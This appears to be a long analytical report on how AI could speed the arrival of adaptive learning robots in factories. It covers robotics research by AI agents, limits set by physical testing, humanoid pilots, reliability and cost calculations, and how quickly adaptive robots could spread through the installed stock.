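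On tasks such as putting pins into 4 mm holes and cutting a zip tie, the agents succeeded 99% of the time. But a robot could retry up to eight times before an attempt counted as a failure. If the tries were independent, a success rate of about 40% per try would be enough to reach 99%. They weren't independent, since the robot could react to its earlier mistakes, so 40% is only a rough guide. The resets also placed the robot at the start of the hardest step, so the pin result doesn't show how reliably it could do the whole job from a messy bin.

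Xiao and colleagues also measured the gap between simulation and reality. They asked three agents, built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to write a program that pushes a T-shaped block into place. All three succeeded in simulation, two of them within about two hours. Two of the three then failed with a real robot, where friction and the block's movements varied between attempts.

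More robots helped, but with diminishing returns. Going from one robot to eight cut the time for the block task from about five hours to two, but used 16 robot-hours instead of five. The cost of running the language models also rose faster than the number of robots. Each robot spent more of its time idle while the agents read about one another's experiments, so faster AI would have sped up this research.

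Other results are less impressive. In *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop*, Yu (2026) built a system in which agents train and test robot models without supervision. Yu assumed that trained models, training software and data collection would all fail routinely, so the system records how well each works. In the one series of models Yu measured, the agents were no better than a human at picking the best version, though they could still save the human's time.

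### The limit set by physical testing

If a 12-month project to automate the bracket station is half software work and half physical testing, finishing the software instantly would still leave six months of testing, so the project would go only twice as fast. The same limit applies when AI speeds up only the coding half of an engineer's job.

More generally, if physical testing takes a share f of the time and AI makes everything else s times faster, the whole project becomes

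1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

times faster.

| Share of time in physical testing | Software work 10 times faster | Software work infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 1.2 times | 1.25 times |

The formula holds testing time fixed, which is too pessimistic. AI could move some tests into simulation, choose more informative experiments or run many robots at once. To make the 12-month project ten times faster, AI would have to eliminate the software work and cut the six months of testing to about five weeks.

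In their 2025 podcast, Sevilla and Edelman disagreed about how much parallel testing could speed up the development of machines. One thought engineers improve a machine mainly by building a version, watching people use it and then building the next. The other suggested running a million experiments at once, at a cost of perhaps tens of billions of dollars, and guessed that this would be like going through the versions six or seven times faster. Even on this optimistic guess, the speedup would be far smaller than the increase in experiments.

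Proving reliability takes especially long. In the pin task, Xiao and colleagues asked for 50 successes in a row. A robot that fails 6% of the time would pass that test about once in 20 tries. To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a factory needs about 3,000 successes in a row, which takes 50 hours at one bracket a minute. For less than one failure in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 successes, or three weeks of continuous work. Ten identical stations could finish the longer test in about two days, but any change to the gripper or software might mean starting again.

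New hardware takes time to manufacture. AI has begun to work on robot design, and *When Search Becomes Memory* (2026) describes a language-model agent that searches for designs and keeps what it learns as reusable skills. But someone still has to build a promising design and test how it wears. If a gripper must survive a million grasps, testing it at one grasp per second takes about 12 days, however quickly the agent designed it. Anthropic also treats designing and building new hardware as a separate problem from controlling an existing robot.

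These delays add up to weeks or months per project, so they don't explain how robots could stay simple for decades while AI surpasses people at research. They could plausibly cause a lag of several years, especially if making robots adaptive takes many rounds of building and testing or large amounts of new data from real workplaces.

### The argument for an industrial explosion

Researchers at the organisation Forethought expect the lag to be short. They argue that once AI can do people's mental work, it will set off an "industrial explosion" in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast conversation between Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, divides this explosion into three phases. AI first directs human workers. Robots then replace the workers and build more robots, and finally factories build things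 atom by atom. Davidson and MacAskill discuss an argument that the economy could double every week, and the natural resources that would limit it. Weekly doubling would multiply output about a thousandfold in ten weeks, so it couldn't last long.

The first phase matters most for factories in the near future. *The Industrial Explosion*, a forum summary of the argument, estimates that AI-directed workers could raise physical output tenfold "within a few years". If that means three to five years, output would double every 11 to 18 months, compared with decades in today's economy.

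The second phase depends on how quickly robots and factories can reproduce themselves. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) calculates this from US government tables that record what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017. Making a robot takes steel, motors, electricity and machine tools, and each of these takes other goods. Binder adds the robots and chips needed to replace workers, assumes that the economy puts all its output into expansion, and finds the fastest rate at which every industry can grow together. At that rate, output doubles about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. If the economy reinvests only half its output, doubling takes 20 months.

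Today's economy can't grow like this because there would be no one to staff the extra factories. Robots would remove that limit, and Binder expects them to be cheap. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces a worker paid $30 an hour would pay for itself after 1,000 hours, or six weeks. If it worked at a quarter of human speed, as some of the best laboratory robots do, it would still be an excellent investment, paying for itself in 24 weeks, ignoring repairs and computing costs.

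The calculation assumes no new technology beyond the AI itself, so the usual limits on research don't slow the growth once it begins. Binder also argues that if people must still do one task in 20, output can grow 20-fold before labour runs short, because workers freed from the other 19 can move to that one. But extra workers can't shorten a three-week physical test. Testing would delay the first capable robots more than it would slow the spread of a design that already works.

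The most doubtful assumption is that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. Binder argues that remote work as a whole requires real-time control, spatial reasoning and physical prediction, and notes that people have done skilled work through remotely controlled machines since the 1940s. If so, the machines are good enough and lack only a competent operator. But the abilities of present AI are very uneven. In Project Fetch, Opus 4.7 finished the software tasks about 19 times faster than the team using Claude, but it couldn't nudge a beach ball back to base. AI could become far better at coding and mathematics without reaching the general ability that Binder's argument depends on, and Binder agrees that current systems aren't close to it.

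Even if such an AI appeared tomorrow, Binder expects the whole economy to take several years to double for the first time, because it would start with few robots and too few of the machine tools that make them. Even electricity supply would grow slowly at first, taking about four years to double. The number of robots would rise from almost none to tens of millions within a few years. In the meantime, most factories would still have people and simple robots.

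### AI as the planner, people as the hands

A factory could stay in the OECD's "Digital-Only AI" scenario for that interval or much longer, with AI planning production while people still handle the brackets. Sevilla and Edelman estimated that about 30% of US working time goes to tasks that people could do entirely remotely, so automating all of those tasks would still leave most work to people.

AI might still change how people work. One of the two speakers, who said "humans make decent robots in a lot of ways," imagined AI showing a worker each movement and pointing out mistakes through a phone or headset. A new employee at the suspension plant could repair a press on the first day with this guidance, and cameras could check every clip. Skilled trades might then pay less, because more people could do the work.

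The two researchers disagreed about how much this would raise production. The sceptic thought moving workers into robot manufacturing might increase its output by 50%, but not much more, because workers are hard to relocate and the factories have a limited number of machines. That is far below the tenfold increase in Forethought's first phase, although the two estimates cover different things. A tenfold increase would require better-trained workers and many more machines, so it depends on how fast AI-directed workers can build the machines.

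Simple robots would also become more useful in this factory. An agent that can connect to an unfamiliar machine in minutes could write a new program for an arm whenever the product changes and test it in simulation overnight. The plant might still need a new gripper or tray, and a technician would have to watch the first few hundred parts. But changeovers that used to take weeks might take a day or two, and preparing the arms for each new job would be much cheaper.

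This arrangement could delay adaptive robots or speed up their development. If guidance makes inexperienced workers productive within an hour, a factory has less reason to pay for a robot that is slower than they are. But headsets and cameras would also record thousands of people handling real parts, along with the instructions they followed and whether each part passed inspection. Robot developers have very little such data, and a company that kept the recordings could use them to train robots to replace the workers.

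## Do learning robots yet earn a place on the production line?

A few learning robots have earned a place, at stations where they repeat one task, but many of those in factories are still on trial. A learning robot here means one that relies at least partly on a trained neural network to see or move. It earns its place if a factory would pay to keep it because it does the job better or more cheaply than a worker or an ordinary machine. A pilot doesn't show this, because a company may run one to learn about the technology, impress investors or use a subsidy.

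### Humanoids on trial

Two humanoids from the American company Figure loaded sheet metal at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, in an 11-month pilot (Assembly Magazine, 2025). A robot took three parts from racks or bins and placed them on a fixture, where conventional robot arms welded them. The robots had to place each part within 5 mm and finish a cycle in 84 seconds. Figure's targets were for more than 99% of cycles to succeed and for no human interventions, but its *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* doesn't give the rates that the robots achieved.

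According to the published totals, the robots loaded about 90,000 parts, or 30,000 sets of three, in about 1,250 hours. That is roughly one set every 150 seconds, although the robots may have spent some of that time waiting for the line. The 1,250 hours equal only 125 ten-hour shifts. The forearm failed more often than any other component of the robots.

In Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Retooling & Maintenance at BMW*, Ulrich Wieland, BMW's head of logistics at the plant, also calls this work a pilot. The newer Figure 03 instead takes unsorted parts from large containers and puts them in a trolley in the order the line needs, according to TimesLIVE's *BMW expands use of humanoid robots at US production plants* (2026). Wieland said in August 2026 that the robots were "still slower than humans", according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*.

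The chief brand officer of the Chinese company UBTech said in January 2026 that its Walker S2 humanoid achieved 30% to 50% of a worker's productivity, according to Jacobs, in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans*. UBTech aims for 80% by 2027. The current range leaves out harder work. It applies only to certain tasks, such as stacking boxes and checking quality, according to Infostart's *Csalódást okoztak a humanoid robotok, de tömegével gyártják őket* (2026). A person also had to change the robot's hand between some tasks.

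UBTech sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, more than 20 times as many as a year earlier, but sales are weak evidence that robots can work on their own. The company used remote control as well as learned models for industrial tasks, according to *Выручка от гуманоидных роботов UBTech выросла на 1445%* (2026), so people may have guided some of the work. An analyst quoted by Infostart says most Chinese humanoids go to government research centres. Factories took only 12.8% of the humanoids shipped worldwide in the same period, and warehouses and logistics firms took 4.9%, according to Gasgoo's *Why Are Humanoid Robots Still Struggling to Enter Factories?* (2026).

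Humanoid robots can work in a factory for a year and produce little. At ZhaoFeng, a Chinese maker of wheel bearings, about a dozen humanoids from Leju Robotics load parts, and City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports a success rate above 98%. Over a year, they produced about 60,000 parts in 1,000 hours of work. A robot takes 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, while a skilled worker takes about 15. If each part took one loading, one worker could have loaded all 60,000 in 250 hours, or about six weeks.

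Some observers think the industry has moved beyond this stage. A researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences says in Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) that growth now comes from commercial use rather than policy-backed pilots. The best support for this view comes from a tablet factory.

### Eight robots on a tablet line

Longcheer, a contract manufacturer, uses eight G2 robots from the Chinese company Agibot to test tablets in Nanchang. Each robot takes a tablet from a conveyor, puts it into a test machine and moves it on according to the result. When a reporter visited the line in June 2026 for Yicai's *速度不及人工、成本高于机械臂，3C代工厂为何重押人形机器人？* (2026), the robots had replaced the eight workers who had done the testing, and the factory had given those workers other jobs.

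Agibot livestreamed the line for six days that month. By the company's count, reported in Okdiario's *China pone robots a trabajar durante 6 días consecutivos*, the robots worked for 64 hours and performed 64,828 tasks with a 99.99% success rate. That implies about six failures, or one every ten hours across all eight robots. The count may not include every hesitation, since viewers saw a robot stop suddenly and recover by itself.

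The robots were also fast enough for the customer's schedule, which required a tablet every 11.25 seconds. They took 9 to 11. A worker used to take nine seconds while running seven test machines, whereas the robot the reporter watched ran four. The line finished 17,625 tablets during the broadcast, an average of one every 13 seconds, though delays elsewhere on the line may have contributed to the slower pace.

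AGIBOT (2026) announced in April that the companies had integrated the robots in four months, but Yicai reports that the teams needed about ten months to reach the June results. Longcheer had already signed a framework order for almost 1,000 robots, worth several hundred million yuan. An order of that size shows more commitment than a pilot, but Longcheer placed it before the robots had proved themselves on the line, and such agreements often let the buyer take fewer. In November, Agibot also agreed to put dozens of G2s on smartphone test lines at Lens Technology, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot Deploys Robots on Smartphone Production Lines* (2026).

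A G2 is still a simple robot in this job. It must train for a new task and pass the customer's tests before it can work on a production line. Yicai reports that robots can reach 100% success on a single task but do much worse on long sequences.

### Machines designed around one job

Some of the most convincing results come from robots that look nothing like people. In Amazon's warehouses, workers push items into crowded fabric shelves more than 14 billion times a year. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that had done this more than 500,000 times in a working warehouse. In March 2025 it stowed 224 items an hour, compared with 243 for people.

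The robot has to handle over a million products and work around elastic bands across the shelves. Neural networks estimate the depth and outline of the items in each bin, and other learned models predict whether a move will succeed. But Hudson and colleagues simplified the physical work with special hardware. One arm pulls the bands aside, a metal plank pushes items together, and small conveyor belts inside the gripper feed the new item into the gap. They preferred several specialised machines to one general robot because the machines were more reliable and could work at the same time. A person still checks the items, removes unsuitable ones and feeds three robot cells.

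By comparison, Galbot's pharmacy robot picked only about 90 boxes an hour and needed training for each new product. Amazon's robot stows items rather than picking them, but it can handle unfamiliar products because its designers built the whole station around one kind of movement. Warehouse robots have also improved greatly since Amazon's first picking contest. *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (2016) reports that the best robot there picked about 30 items an hour and failed 16% of the time, while a person could pick about 400 an hour.

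The South Korean company Neuromeka tested a similar mixture of learning and engineering on a job more like the suspension plant's bracket task. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a two-armed robot pushed three flexible cables into each electric motor and soldered them. Dedicated machines already handled the rest of the line, but people still did this step because the cables bend and the holes vary in position. The gap around each cable was only 0.3 to 0.6 mm.

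The robot uses programmed movements for motions that are always the same. A learned controller picks up the motor, and others guide the cable and the soldering iron. If a force sensor under the motor detects that a cable is stuck, the robot pulls back a few millimetres and tries again. This way, Kim and colleagues needed less than 20 minutes of recordings per task. In the simulated peg experiments by Xu and colleagues, no amount of demonstration data would have achieved a fit this tight, so good engineering can replace a great deal of data.

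The robot made 108 motors in five hours and ten minutes, and 322 of its 324 cable operations succeeded. If the two failures affected different motors, 98% of the motors came out right the first time. Each motor took the robot 159 seconds, compared with 141 for an experienced worker. The operator had been soldering for about half of each production cycle. With the robot soldering, the operator could test finished motors and run another machine, and had to load or unload the robot only every 12 to 15 minutes.

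This was a single run in Neuromeka's own factory, reported by the company's staff, and Amazon's engineers also evaluated their own robot. None of the figures from BMW, UBTech, ZhaoFeng or Longcheer comes from an independent audit either, though Yicai's reporter watched the Longcheer robots at work.

### Why 99% isn't enough

A robot with a success rate that sounds excellent in a laboratory can still fail often enough to cause trouble in a factory. The table is based on an assumed rate of one cycle a minute, or 480 in an eight-hour shift. The last column gives the chance of finishing a ten-step job if each step succeeds at the rate on the left and any failed step ruins the job.

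| Success rate | Failures per shift | Ten steps in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | About 10 | 82% |
| 99% | About 5 | 90% |
| 99.9% | One every two shifts | 99% |
| 99.99% | One every 21 shifts | 99.9% |

The cost of a failure depends on how much other work it stops. Suppose a robot attempts a task 60 times an hour, and each failure causes a jam that takes five minutes to clear while 20 workers, who cost $30 an hour each, wait. At 99% success, the line stops for about three minutes an hour on average, which wastes $30 of labour. At 99.9%, it wastes $3. A stock of finished parts between stations can keep the other workers busy during a short stop, but it takes up space and ties up money.

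Xiaomi says its humanoid succeeds 98% of the time at handling nuts in its car factory, compared with about 99% for people (Chip.pl, *Robot awansował z praktykanta. Tylko jeden punkt dzieli robota Xiaomi od człowieka*, 2026). At the line's fastest pace of 76 seconds per cycle, the robot would fail almost eight times a shift and a person about four. But a worker who drops a nut picks up another, while a robot may need someone to help, so the same failure rate can disrupt production much more when a robot does the job.

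The success rate of Xiaomi's robot rose from 90.2% in March 2026 to 98% in July, which means its failure rate fell almost fivefold. Another cut of that proportion would bring the success rate to about 99.6%, just above the 99.5% that Yicai says electronics factories require. But rare failures may be harder to remove, because each may have a different cause and engineers see fewer examples of it.

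A success rate can also hide human help. *Habilis-β* (2026), a robot-model paper, proposes a fairer test in which the robot repeats its task continuously, typically for an hour. The researchers count how much work it completes and how often a person has to step in, including every time the robot takes too long. This would expose a robot that nearly always succeeds in the end but needs many slow retries.

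Even an hour is a short test for a production robot. According to Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026), a robot at a Chinese electronics manufacturer completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error. If the tasks were independent, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate under those conditions is below about 0.13%. But this is little evidence of how it would perform after a month, when the gripper has worn down or a new batch of parts arrives. At ZhaoFeng, Leju had to keep adding training data from the production line because of oil stains, changing light and people walking past. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) also warns that a factory's demands for speed, safety and quality can reveal weaknesses in robot foundation models that did well in the laboratory.

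### What an hour of robot work costs

To compare a robot with a worker, a factory needs to know what it costs to get the work that a person would do in an hour:

cost per human-equivalent hour = (purchase and integration cost ÷ lifetime hours + running cost + supervision) ÷ relative output

Relative output is the robot's output per hour divided by a worker's. Suppose a robot costs $100,000 to buy and install and lasts 15,000 hours, which comes to $6.67 an hour. Electricity and repairs add $2 an hour, and supervision adds $6, a fifth of the time of a technician who costs $30 an hour, for a total of $14.67. At 40% relative output, the robot then costs about $37 to do what a worker does in an hour. At 80%, it costs about $18. To match the cost of a worker at $30 an hour, the robot needs a relative output of about 49%.

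| Change to the example | Cost at 40% output | Cost at 80% output |
|---|---|---|
| None | $37 | $18 |
| Purchase and integration cost half as much | $28 | $14 |
| The robot lasts 5,000 hours | $70 | $35 |
| Each robot needs its own technician | $97 | $48 |

Cheaper robots help only so much, because the machine's price is only part of the cost. Analysts quoted in TechTarget's *Humanoid robots not quite ready for primetime* say the bigger problem is fitting humanoids into a factory and redesigning its work around them. The amount of human help a robot needs matters most, because one that needs constant attention costs more than the worker it replaces, even at 80% output.

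The assumed lifetime is also optimistic for a new kind of robot. Figure's robots ran for 1,250 hours at BMW, and Longcheer's had collected almost 3,000 hours of working data by June 2026. Someone in the industry told Yicai that robots should run for more than 10,000 hours before a factory can judge their stability and maintenance costs. A single robot working one shift a day would take about five years to reach that total.

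The result also depends on wages. Longcheer's ordinary workers earn 6,000 to 7,000 yuan a month, or roughly $900 to $1,000, plus insurance and allowances. At 200 hours a month, that is about $5 an hour, so a robot costing $14.67 an hour would lose money there even if it worked as fast as a person. But technicians are also cheaper in China, and Agibot says a G2 costs about as much as two years of a worker's labour. If the robot replaced one worker on each of two daily shifts, it would pay for itself in about a year, not counting repairs and supervision.

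A slow robot can compensate by working longer. An analyst at Daiwa Capital Markets told the Financial Times that 80% of human efficiency could be enough because robots don't need breaks or holidays. At that rate, a robot that works 20 hours a day does as much as two people on eight-hour shifts. The longer hours spread the purchase cost over more work each year, but the robot still needs supervision at night.

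Batteries make a robot's work more expensive if it has to stop to charge. If the $100,000 robot spends a third of its life charging, it works for 10,000 hours instead of 15,000, and its cost at 40% output rises from $37 to $45. Swapping batteries avoids nearly all of this loss. A G2 runs for about four hours, and workers at Longcheer change its battery during the lunch break. UBTech says its new Walker S3 can work for eight hours with battery changes of about 30 seconds, but nobody has independently checked the robot's published specifications, according to Kiến Thức's *Robot hình người Walker S3 thay pin trong 30 giây*. A fixed arm plugs into the wall, so it never has to stop to charge.

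Safety measures can reduce a robot's output more than charging does. Factories traditionally keep fast robots behind fences, but people have to come close to many learning robots to bring parts. Neuromeka's robot had no fence, so a laser scanner and a neural network monitored the area around it. The robot slowed down when something came near and stopped when it came nearer. These pauses raised the average time per motor from 159 seconds to about 172, which cut output by about 8%. A worker who takes 141 seconds per motor and rests for ten minutes in every hour averages 169 seconds over a shift, about the same as the robot.

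A factory also has to show that an installation is safe, and a new gripper, speed or layout can mean assessing it again. Suppose each assessment costs $10,000. This hardly matters if the robot does the same job for 15,000 hours. If it changes jobs every 1,000 hours, the assessments add $10 an hour and raise its cost at 80% output from $18 to about $31. Frequent job changes would then make the robot too expensive, even though flexibility is its main advantage. Walking robots are also harder to stop safely, because a two-legged robot may fall over if its power is cut in an emergency, while an arm can freeze in place.

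### When a simpler machine wins

A more capable robot is worth paying for only if the job needs its abilities. At a station like ZhaoFeng's, a fixed arm can load a part in as little as 10 seconds, compared with 15 for a worker and 35 to 40 for the humanoid. The arm is fast because engineers have set up the job so that it has nothing to work out.

Engineers can also redesign the product. At the suspension plant, they could make the bracket symmetrical so it fits either way round, slope the edge of the hole to guide it in, or replace several clips with one moulded part. The supplier could deliver the brackets in trays instead of loose in a bin. Each change makes the job easier for any robot, but it helps the simple robot most because the adaptive robot's extra skill is no longer needed.

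At high volume, the factory recovers the cost of this preparation. The next example uses the speeds from ZhaoFeng and invented costs. The fixed station's set-up cost includes its purchase price because the factory builds the station for one product.

| Method | Set-up per product | Time per part | Cost per hour | Cost per part after set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed station | $200,000 | 10 seconds | $8 | 2.2 cents |
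| Worker | None | 15 seconds | $30 | 12.5 cents |
| Learning robot | $20,000 | 40 seconds | $14.67 | 16.3 cents |
| Learning robot at twice the speed | $20,000 | 20 seconds | $14.67 | 8.1 cents |

If the learning robot takes 40 seconds per part, a worker costs less however many parts the factory makes. At 20 seconds, the robot is the cheapest choice for runs of about 460,000 to 3 million parts, with a worker cheaper for shorter runs and the fixed station cheaper for longer ones. The range in which the learning robot is cheapest can therefore be narrow.

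Progress in digital AI could narrow the range further. If AI wrote the programs and designed the trays, and this cut the cost of setting up a fixed station to $50,000, the station would beat the faster learning robot above about 500,000 parts. The learning robot would then be the best choice only between 460,000 and 500,000 parts. Better AI could therefore keep factories on simple robots for longer, unless it also makes learning robots faster or much cheaper to prepare.

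Understanding AI points out that factories have already automated most of the tasks that justify a large engineering effort, so learning robots mainly compete for the rest. Ben Armstrong of MIT told the New York Times that a humanoid can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem". General Motors is testing robots with arms and hands but no legs, because its product chief isn't convinced that legs are useful in a factory. Longcheer itself tests phones with fixed arms, which are faster than the G2s. The manager of its robot project still considers fixed arms the best choice for a single process.

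### Short runs, cables and cloth

Longcheer wants learning robots because its products change often. Electronics factories used to have two or three years between product generations, but someone in the industry told Yicai that the interval has recently fallen to about six months. Orders often peak at the start and then decline, so a factory may not recover the cost of a special machine before the product changes. At 3,000 tablets a day, a factory would make roughly half a million in six months, which is close to the point in the invented example where the faster learning robot starts to beat a worker.

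Small firms have the same problem on a smaller scale. For a run of a few hundred parts, a person is usually still the most flexible option. ZhaoFeng's humanoids work at 15 stations and handle more than ten types of part, but they needed about 15,000 practice grasps before they could hold the parts steadily, which is a lot of preparation for a short run. Unitree, another Chinese humanoid maker, has worked with car factories since 2024. Its founder says its robots do only simple assembly, less efficiently than people, and need retraining for each new task.

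Soft materials are hard for fixed machines to handle, even in large volumes, because no tray can hold a cable or a piece of cloth in shape. Aitu, a Chinese sewing-technology company, is testing robots that separate pieces of fabric and line them up for sewing. Xinhua reports that they separate one type of fabric successfully 97% of the time and that more than 98% of the resulting sewing passes inspection. At these rates, about 95 of every 100 attempts produce a good piece. Aitu estimates that a robot would pay for itself in about 18 months, so a success rate well below 99% may be good enough where mistakes cost little and a worker can correct them quickly. Xiaomi's robot has reached only 90% in sorting flexible console panels, a job that needs force sensors because the panels bend and catch on their container.

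Cable work shows how uneven progress is. City News Service reports that humanoids aren't expected to assemble a car's wiring harness, the long branching bundle of cables that connects its electrical parts, for at least eight years. Neuromeka's robot could already insert short cables at close to a worker's speed, but it had a special holder for the cables, a seat that kept the motor still, and only three holes to find. The recordings took less than 20 minutes per task, so most of the work of moving such a robot to another product would probably be designing the new holder and seat, programming the fixed movements and proving the whole station safe.

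## How fast would better robots spread through factories?

If robot makers sold only adaptive robots from 2027, most robots in use would still be simple until 2031. If adaptive robots won customers gradually, simple robots could remain the majority until about 2041. Factories keep their robots for a decade or more, and many firms lack the engineers to install new ones. Adaptive robots would spread faster if factories could upgrade the arms they already own, or if they bought far more robots than they do now.

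### Where the five million robots are

Factories installed just over 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than in 2024, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The number of robots in use rose 9% to 5 million, more than double the number seven years earlier.

| Country | Installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% | 59% |
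| United States | 38,500 | +12% | 6% |
| Japan | 36,200 | −19% | 6% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% | 5% |
| Germany | Just under 25,000 | −8% | 4% |
| India | 10,500 | +15% | 2% |

China accounted for essentially all of the growth. Factories in the rest of the world installed about 247,000 robots in 2025, the same as the year before. In the European Union, installations fell by 11%, according to *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* (Popa, 2026).

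*World Robotics 2025* (Müller, 2025) reports that electronics firms bought 24% of new robots worldwide in 2024, car makers and their suppliers 23%, and metal and machinery firms 16%. Plastics and chemicals firms bought 5% and food firms 4%. For 14% of the robots, the buyer's industry is unknown. In China in 2025, electronics firms still bought the most robots (96,400), but car makers bought 38% more than in 2024 and metal and machinery firms 44% more, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026).

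Manufacturing still has few robots for the size of its workforce. IFR's *Robot Density Highest in South Korea, Singapore and Germany* (2026) gives a world average of 152 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, or one for every 66. South Korea has 1,066, Germany 469, the United States 323 and China 193. If the world matched South Korea's density, factories would have about 35 million robots, but few countries make as many cars and electronics for their size.

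Density figures also depend on how statisticians count workers. IFR (2025) gave China 567 robots per 10,000 employees for 2024, but a later IFR release on Business Wire gave 166. The figure fell because the IFR now uses employment data from China's economic census, which evidently includes many more factory workers.

None of these figures shows how capable the robots are. The IFR classifies robots by mechanical structure, such as whether an arm has rotary or sliding joints, and by industry and application. An arm that repeats one path can fall into the same categories as one that runs a robot foundation model. "Assembling", for example, covers both driving the same screw all day and fitting mixed parts from a bin.

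The count also leaves out a lot of simple automation. Müller explains that it excludes machinery dedicated to one job, such as loaders built for a machine tool or equipment that only places components on circuit boards. The figure of 5 million therefore understates how much factories depend on simple machines.

### How long until half the robots are adaptive?

All figures for the number of robots in use are estimates. For every country except Japan, which supplies its own figure, the IFR adds up the last 12 years of installations, assuming that each robot works for exactly 12 years. A pilot study in 2000 suggested that the average might be closer to 15 years, while Müller expects some of the low-cost robots now on sale to last less than five.

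The same method gives a rough answer to how quickly adaptive robots could replace simple ones. Suppose sales grow by a fraction g each year, every robot lasts L years, and all robots sold from a certain date are adaptive. If q = 1/(1 + g), each year's sales are q times the next year's. After n years, for n up to L, the adaptive share of the stock is

(1 − qⁿ) / (1 − qᴸ).

The numerator is proportional to the number of robots sold in the last n years, and the denominator to the number still in use. The IFR expects installations to reach 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, growth of about 7% a year. Its previous forecast of 575,000 for 2025 was too low. With 7% growth and a 12-year life, the adaptive share is 43% after four years and 52% after five. If every robot sold from the start of 2027 were adaptive, half the stock would be adaptive by late 2031.

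A sudden switch like this is unrealistic, so the next table also includes two gradual ones. In these, adaptive robots make up 5% or 10% of sales in 2027, and their share rises by the same number of percentage points every year.

| Adaptive share of sales | 7% growth, 12-year life | 7% growth, 15-year life | No growth, 12-year life | No growth, 15-year life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% from 2027 | 4.8 years | 5.6 years | 6 years | 7.5 years |
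| Rises 10 points a year | 9.6 years | 10.4 years | 10.5 years | 12 years |
| Rises 5 points a year | 14.7 years | 15.7 years | 15.5 years | 17 years |

How quickly sales of adaptive robots rise matters much more than how long the old robots last. Raising the service life from 12 to 15 years adds about one to two years to the time adaptive robots take to spread, while a slow rise in sales adds about ten.

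Even the slowest row may start too early. Five percent of the installations expected in 2027 is about 35,000 robots, far more than the 921 humanoids UBTech sold in the first half of 2026, which were still simple robots. If adaptive robots instead reached 5% of sales in 2030 and their share then rose by 5 percentage points a year, they would make up half the stock around 2044.

The adaptive share of sales might also stop rising, since fixed arms would still suit jobs that never change. If adaptive robots never exceeded 40% of sales, they would never make up half the stock, however good they became. But their share of the stock could be misleading, because adaptive robots might have taken over most of the work that people now do by hand while simple arms kept welding car bodies.

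The calculation could also underestimate how fast adaptive robots would spread, because it assumes that total sales of simple and adaptive robots will match the IFR's forecast. Robots that could do many more jobs would attract many more buyers. If factories bought 2 million adaptive robots a year from 2027, about three times total robot sales in 2026, adaptive robots would outnumber simple ones before the end of 2029, even if factories retired no simple robots early. Binder's argument for an industrial explosion implies even faster growth, but it assumes AI that can do every remote job.

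### Why having a robot to sell isn't enough

Most firms have never used a robot. In the US Census Bureau's Annual Business Survey, about 2% of firms reported using robots between 2016 and 2018. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 7% of EU firms with at least ten employees used robots in 2018, as did about 25% of large firms. These surveys are old, and they include shops and offices that have no use for a robot arm. Firms that use robots also tend to be big, so their share of workers is much larger than their share of firms. Still, in 2025 Müller described the share of companies with robots as "rather small", more than 60 years after General Motors installed the first industrial robot.

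Engineering is one reason robots spread slowly through factories. A factory usually needs much more than a robot arm, including grippers, cameras, conveyors, safety equipment and software that connects them. Many buyers hire a system integrator, a firm that combines these parts into a working station. Müller says a lack of integrators is "quite often the bottleneck", especially for small and medium-sized firms. Government subsidies may not solve this, because they mainly help firms that already know what they want a robot to do.

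The number of engineers can limit how many robots are installed. Suppose each new robot takes 400 hours of engineering. The roughly 700,000 robots expected in 2027 would then take 280 million hours, or a year's work for about 156,000 engineers. Doubling the number of robots would require another 156,000 engineers, and training them would take years. If AI agents and adaptive robots cut the engineering to 40 hours per robot, about 16,000 engineers could handle the original 700,000.

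This is already happening to some extent with simple jobs. Many suppliers sell arms that a worker can program by guiding them by hand, and some offer ready-made programs online, so a customer may not need an integrator. Adaptive robots might make harder jobs as easy to set up. But the eight robots on Longcheer's tablet line took about ten months to reach their reported performance, which suggests that learning robots don't yet save much setup work.

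A plant may also need to change its layout. A car factory can't easily stop a profitable line to rebuild one station, so it usually makes large changes when a new model arrives or during a planned shutdown. Suppose the suspension plant redesigns its line every six years. If good adaptive robots become available at a random point in that cycle, the plant waits three years on average before it buys any, in addition to the time it takes to test them.

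### Productivity can fall before it rises

A factory may also do worse for a while after it adopts better technology. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used Census Bureau data on US manufacturers for 2017 and 2021, and found that adopting AI reduced productivity and profits in the short run. Adopters also ended up with more half-finished goods, bought more industrial robots and cut jobs, which is consistent with firms disrupting their main production process to change it.

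The losses were concentrated in older firms. Among older plants, about a third of the loss came from giving up structured management practices, such as tracking production targets. Manufacturers that adopted AI before 2017 grew faster later. Economists call this pattern a J-curve, because performance dips and then climbs above its starting point.

A dip like this can slow adoption even if the technology eventually pays. If a plant's output falls by 5% for two years and then settles 5% above its old level, the plant doesn't recover its losses until the end of the fourth year. A manager who expects to change jobs in three years, or a small firm that can't survive two bad years, has good reason to wait. Once a few competitors have adopted the technology, though, others can copy what worked and might have a shallower dip.

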